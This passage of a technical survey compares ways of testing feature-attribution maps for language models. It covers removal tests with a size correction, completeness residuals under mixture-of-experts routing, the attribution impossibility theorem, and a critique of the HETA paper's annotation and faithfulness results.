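Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of tokens. Suppose one map scores three words 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, and another scores them 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Without correction, the maps keep 0.84 and 1.4 words on average. With $\pi$ at 0.47, the correction raises the first map's scores to the power of one half, which makes them equal to the second map's. The correction never changes how a map ranks the words, and a map no longer gains an advantage from having larger scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve.

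The Grad-ELLM paper tested nine sets of scores, including random ones and those from its own method, on versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over five datasets, every method beat random scores on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM led on one model with 0.919, against 0.779 for random scores. On the other model, it scored 0.520 against 0.499 for random scores, and two gradient methods did worse than random.

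ReAGent was close to random on comprehensiveness in both cases. This wasn't a fair test of the method, because Huang and Chan stopped it after at most 32 rounds to save time, while Zhao and Shan's runs averaged between 108 and 364 rounds.

Huang and Chan found that the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text was kept (or, for comprehensiveness, marked for removal). This is their most important result for readers of attribution maps, who usually look at the few highest-scored words, where these tests found no advantage. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank those words wrongly or the model needs more context before any selection can help.

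Even with the correction, the altered input is unnatural because the test still zeroes embeddings. The correction also doesn't settle whether the model should recompute its attention after the change. In Huang and Chan's main results it does, which mixes the effect of losing a word's content with the effect of attention shifting to other words. They also offer a version of the test that keeps the original attention weights fixed.

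### When the scores don't add up

Completeness, the guarantee that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$, offers a check that removes no words. The residual is the part of that change the scores miss:

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\left| \sum_i a_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big) \right|}{\left| F(x) - F(x') \right|}$$

With enough steps, Integrated Gradients should bring the residual close to zero if the output changes smoothly along the path from the baseline to the input. The output doesn't change smoothly in a mixture-of-experts model such as Nguyen's, where a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The router can switch experts as the input moves along the path, which makes the output jump.

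Suppose a model has one input, $x$, and a router that chooses between two experts. When $x$ is below 0.5, the router picks an expert that outputs $x$. Otherwise, it picks one that outputs $x + 2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1. The residual is 2, or 67% of the change in output, and extra integration steps don't reduce it because the gradients don't reflect the jump.

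Nguyen measured the residual on OLMoE-1B-7B for 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every step, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When the router had to reuse its choices for the real input, the median fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200, and the residual was lower than with fresh choices on 57 of the 60 questions. Two other mixture-of-experts models also had large, erratic residuals with fresh routing. A programming error is an unlikely cause of these residuals, because the same program produced almost exactly complete attributions on a linear model, where the right answer is known.

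Fixing the routes also changes what the scores explain. In the example above, if the second expert is kept throughout, the output rises from 2 to 3, and the score of 1 accounts for the whole rise. But this leaves out the jump of 2. If a word in the prompt matters mainly because it sends a token to a different expert, a map with fixed routes can miss it. This is the conditioning choice in Nguyen's contract, applied inside the model.

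A ranking can be useful even when the residual is large. Nguyen also ran the deletion test and its reverse, the insertion test, which reveals the highest-scored tokens first. The ranking beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. Its advantage correlated only weakly with the residual (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Random deletion also damages the text, so the comparison controls for some of the damage, but not all of it, because different rankings can damage a text to very different degrees.

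### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Completeness doesn't guarantee that a method is useful either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that methods with two properties can do no better than random guessing on some tasks. These tasks include finding inputs that a model relies on but shouldn't, and working out which change to the input would alter the outcome. According to Nguyen's summary of the theorem, the two properties are completeness and linearity, which means that a method's scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

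A simplified case with one input shows how completeness can leave such a task unsolved. Take three functions that are all 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the actual input $x = 2$:

- $x/2$, which keeps rising after 2
- $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at 2
- a function that climbs to 2 at $x = 1$ and is falling when it reaches $x = 2$

Any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in every case, because that is the total change in the output. The score is therefore the same whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Trying a slightly larger $x$ immediately shows which of these happens.

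The theorem shows that such methods can fail, not that they fail on every task or model, so it doesn't conflict with the 91% result. It also applies only to methods with both properties. Erasure isn't complete, since its scores added up to twice the output in the earlier example of the minimum of two inputs. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem doesn't apply to it there. This is no reason to trust it more on such a model, because losing completeness doesn't benefit the user.

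### Agreement with annotated evidence

Another common test compares an attribution map with words that someone has marked as the right evidence, as in the BLiMP experiments. The comparison measures plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the model used those words.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published in April 2026, claim both better faithfulness and closer alignment with human annotations. Their method, HETA, gives input token $i$ the score

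$$a_i = M_i \,(0.5\, S_i + 0.5\, I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that leads to the target. $I_i$ measures how far the next-token probabilities shift when the token is masked. $S_i$ measures curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes, and is meant to find influence where the gradient is zero. It can't do so in one of the paper's examples of a vanishing gradient, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, because the function is flat there and the curvature is also zero.

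#### What the alignment test compared

Each of the 2,000 test items joins part of a story to a science passage and asks a question that only the passage answers. According to the ethics statement, two language models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) labelled the evidence, although the abstract and a table caption refer to human annotations. The researchers kept the tokens that both models had marked. As a check, two human experts labelled 200 items, and the models' shared labels had a precision of about 0.93 and a recall of about 0.88 against theirs. The paper compares the attribution maps with the models' labels but reports no direct comparison with the human labels.

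The labels mark the words that support the answer, but a model that had learned in training that photosynthesis mainly takes place in the leaves might barely use those words. A faithful map would then score badly against the labels.

The reported scores are also hard to interpret. The measure adds up the attribution on the labelled tokens and subtracts the attribution on the story. HETA's attributions can't be negative, and the paper scales them to sum to one, so the result can't exceed 1, but the paper reports scores between 4.25 and 5.10.

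#### The faithfulness comparison

HETA also leads by a wide margin on the soft measures. On one task with GPT-J, it scores 10.3 on soft comprehensiveness, while ReAGent scores 1.68. Pramanik and colleagues did not control how much text each method kept. Another problem is that five of the nine baseline rows for GPT-J match rows in the ReAGent paper on all six figures after rounding. The table shows the three figures for soft comprehensiveness.

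| Row in the HETA paper | Scores | Matching row in the ReAGent paper | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87, 1.54, 1.38 | Integrated Gradients | 1.865, 1.536, 1.384 |
| ContextCite | 1.42, 1.46, 0.49 | Gradient times input | 1.423, 1.463, 0.490 |
| TDD-backward | 1.10, 1.89, 0.11 | Gradient SHAP | 1.101, 1.892, 0.108 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41, 0.25, 1.91 | LIME | 0.412, 0.249, 1.906 |
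| fAML | 0.21, 0.05, 0.21 | Attention rollout | 0.209, 0.047, 0.211 |

Four of the five matching results appear under a different method's name, and the ReAGent figures are averages over six models, not results for GPT-J. The HETA paper doesn't explain the match. Until someone repeats the experiment, HETA's large lead is not reliable evidence. On a standard deletion test in the appendix, HETA scored 0.60 and the runner-up 0.59, a difference smaller than the variation the paper allows for between runs.

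#### Checking the evidence against the model

Annotation is more useful when researchers first check the model's behaviour. In the test with the flight to Japan, Zhao and Shan kept only prompts for which the model made the same prediction with and without an irrelevant sentence, so a map that gives that sentence a lot of credit is suspect. On a small GPT-2, the words selected by averaged attention included the key word, such as "Japan", in 94% of cases and avoided the irrelevant sentence in 71%. Attention rollout, which follows attention through the layers, avoided the irrelevant sentence in 93% of cases but found the key word in only 36%. A method needs to score well on both measures, since one that highlights nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance.

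### Which test fits which question

The choice of test should follow from what the reader wants to do with the map.

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Would changing these words change the output? | Fluent edits to the words, followed by a new run of the model |
| Does the map rank the whole input well? | Removal that keeps the same expected amount of text for every method |
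| Do the scores account for the full change from the baseline? | The completeness residual, with the routing rule stated |
| Did the model use this passage? | Evidence whose effect on the model has been checked separately |
| Does the map look sensible to people? | Human annotation |

Nguyen's rule is that a test should measure the score a map explains. A contrastive map explains the difference between the target's logit and the foil's, so it needs a test of that difference, not of the target's probability alone. If an edit lowers both logits equally, the target may lose probability to a third word while its odds against the foil stay the same.

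None of these tests shows that more readable maps are also more faithful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh made every method contrastive, so their results include no non-contrastive maps. Huang and Chan didn't study readability, and say that without large user studies it is hard to know whether dense or sparse maps are easier to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues report both faithfulness and alignment, but they measure alignment against labels from language models.

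A direct comparison would need ordinary and contrastive maps of the same generated words. Researchers could edit the highest-scored words in each map while keeping the text fluent, then measure the change in the target's logit and in the difference between the target's and foil's logits. They could separately test how well people predict the model's behaviour with each map. The counterfactual editors would need retraining, because they were trained to make edits that produce a given label for a whole text, rather than edits that favour a particular foil for a generated word.
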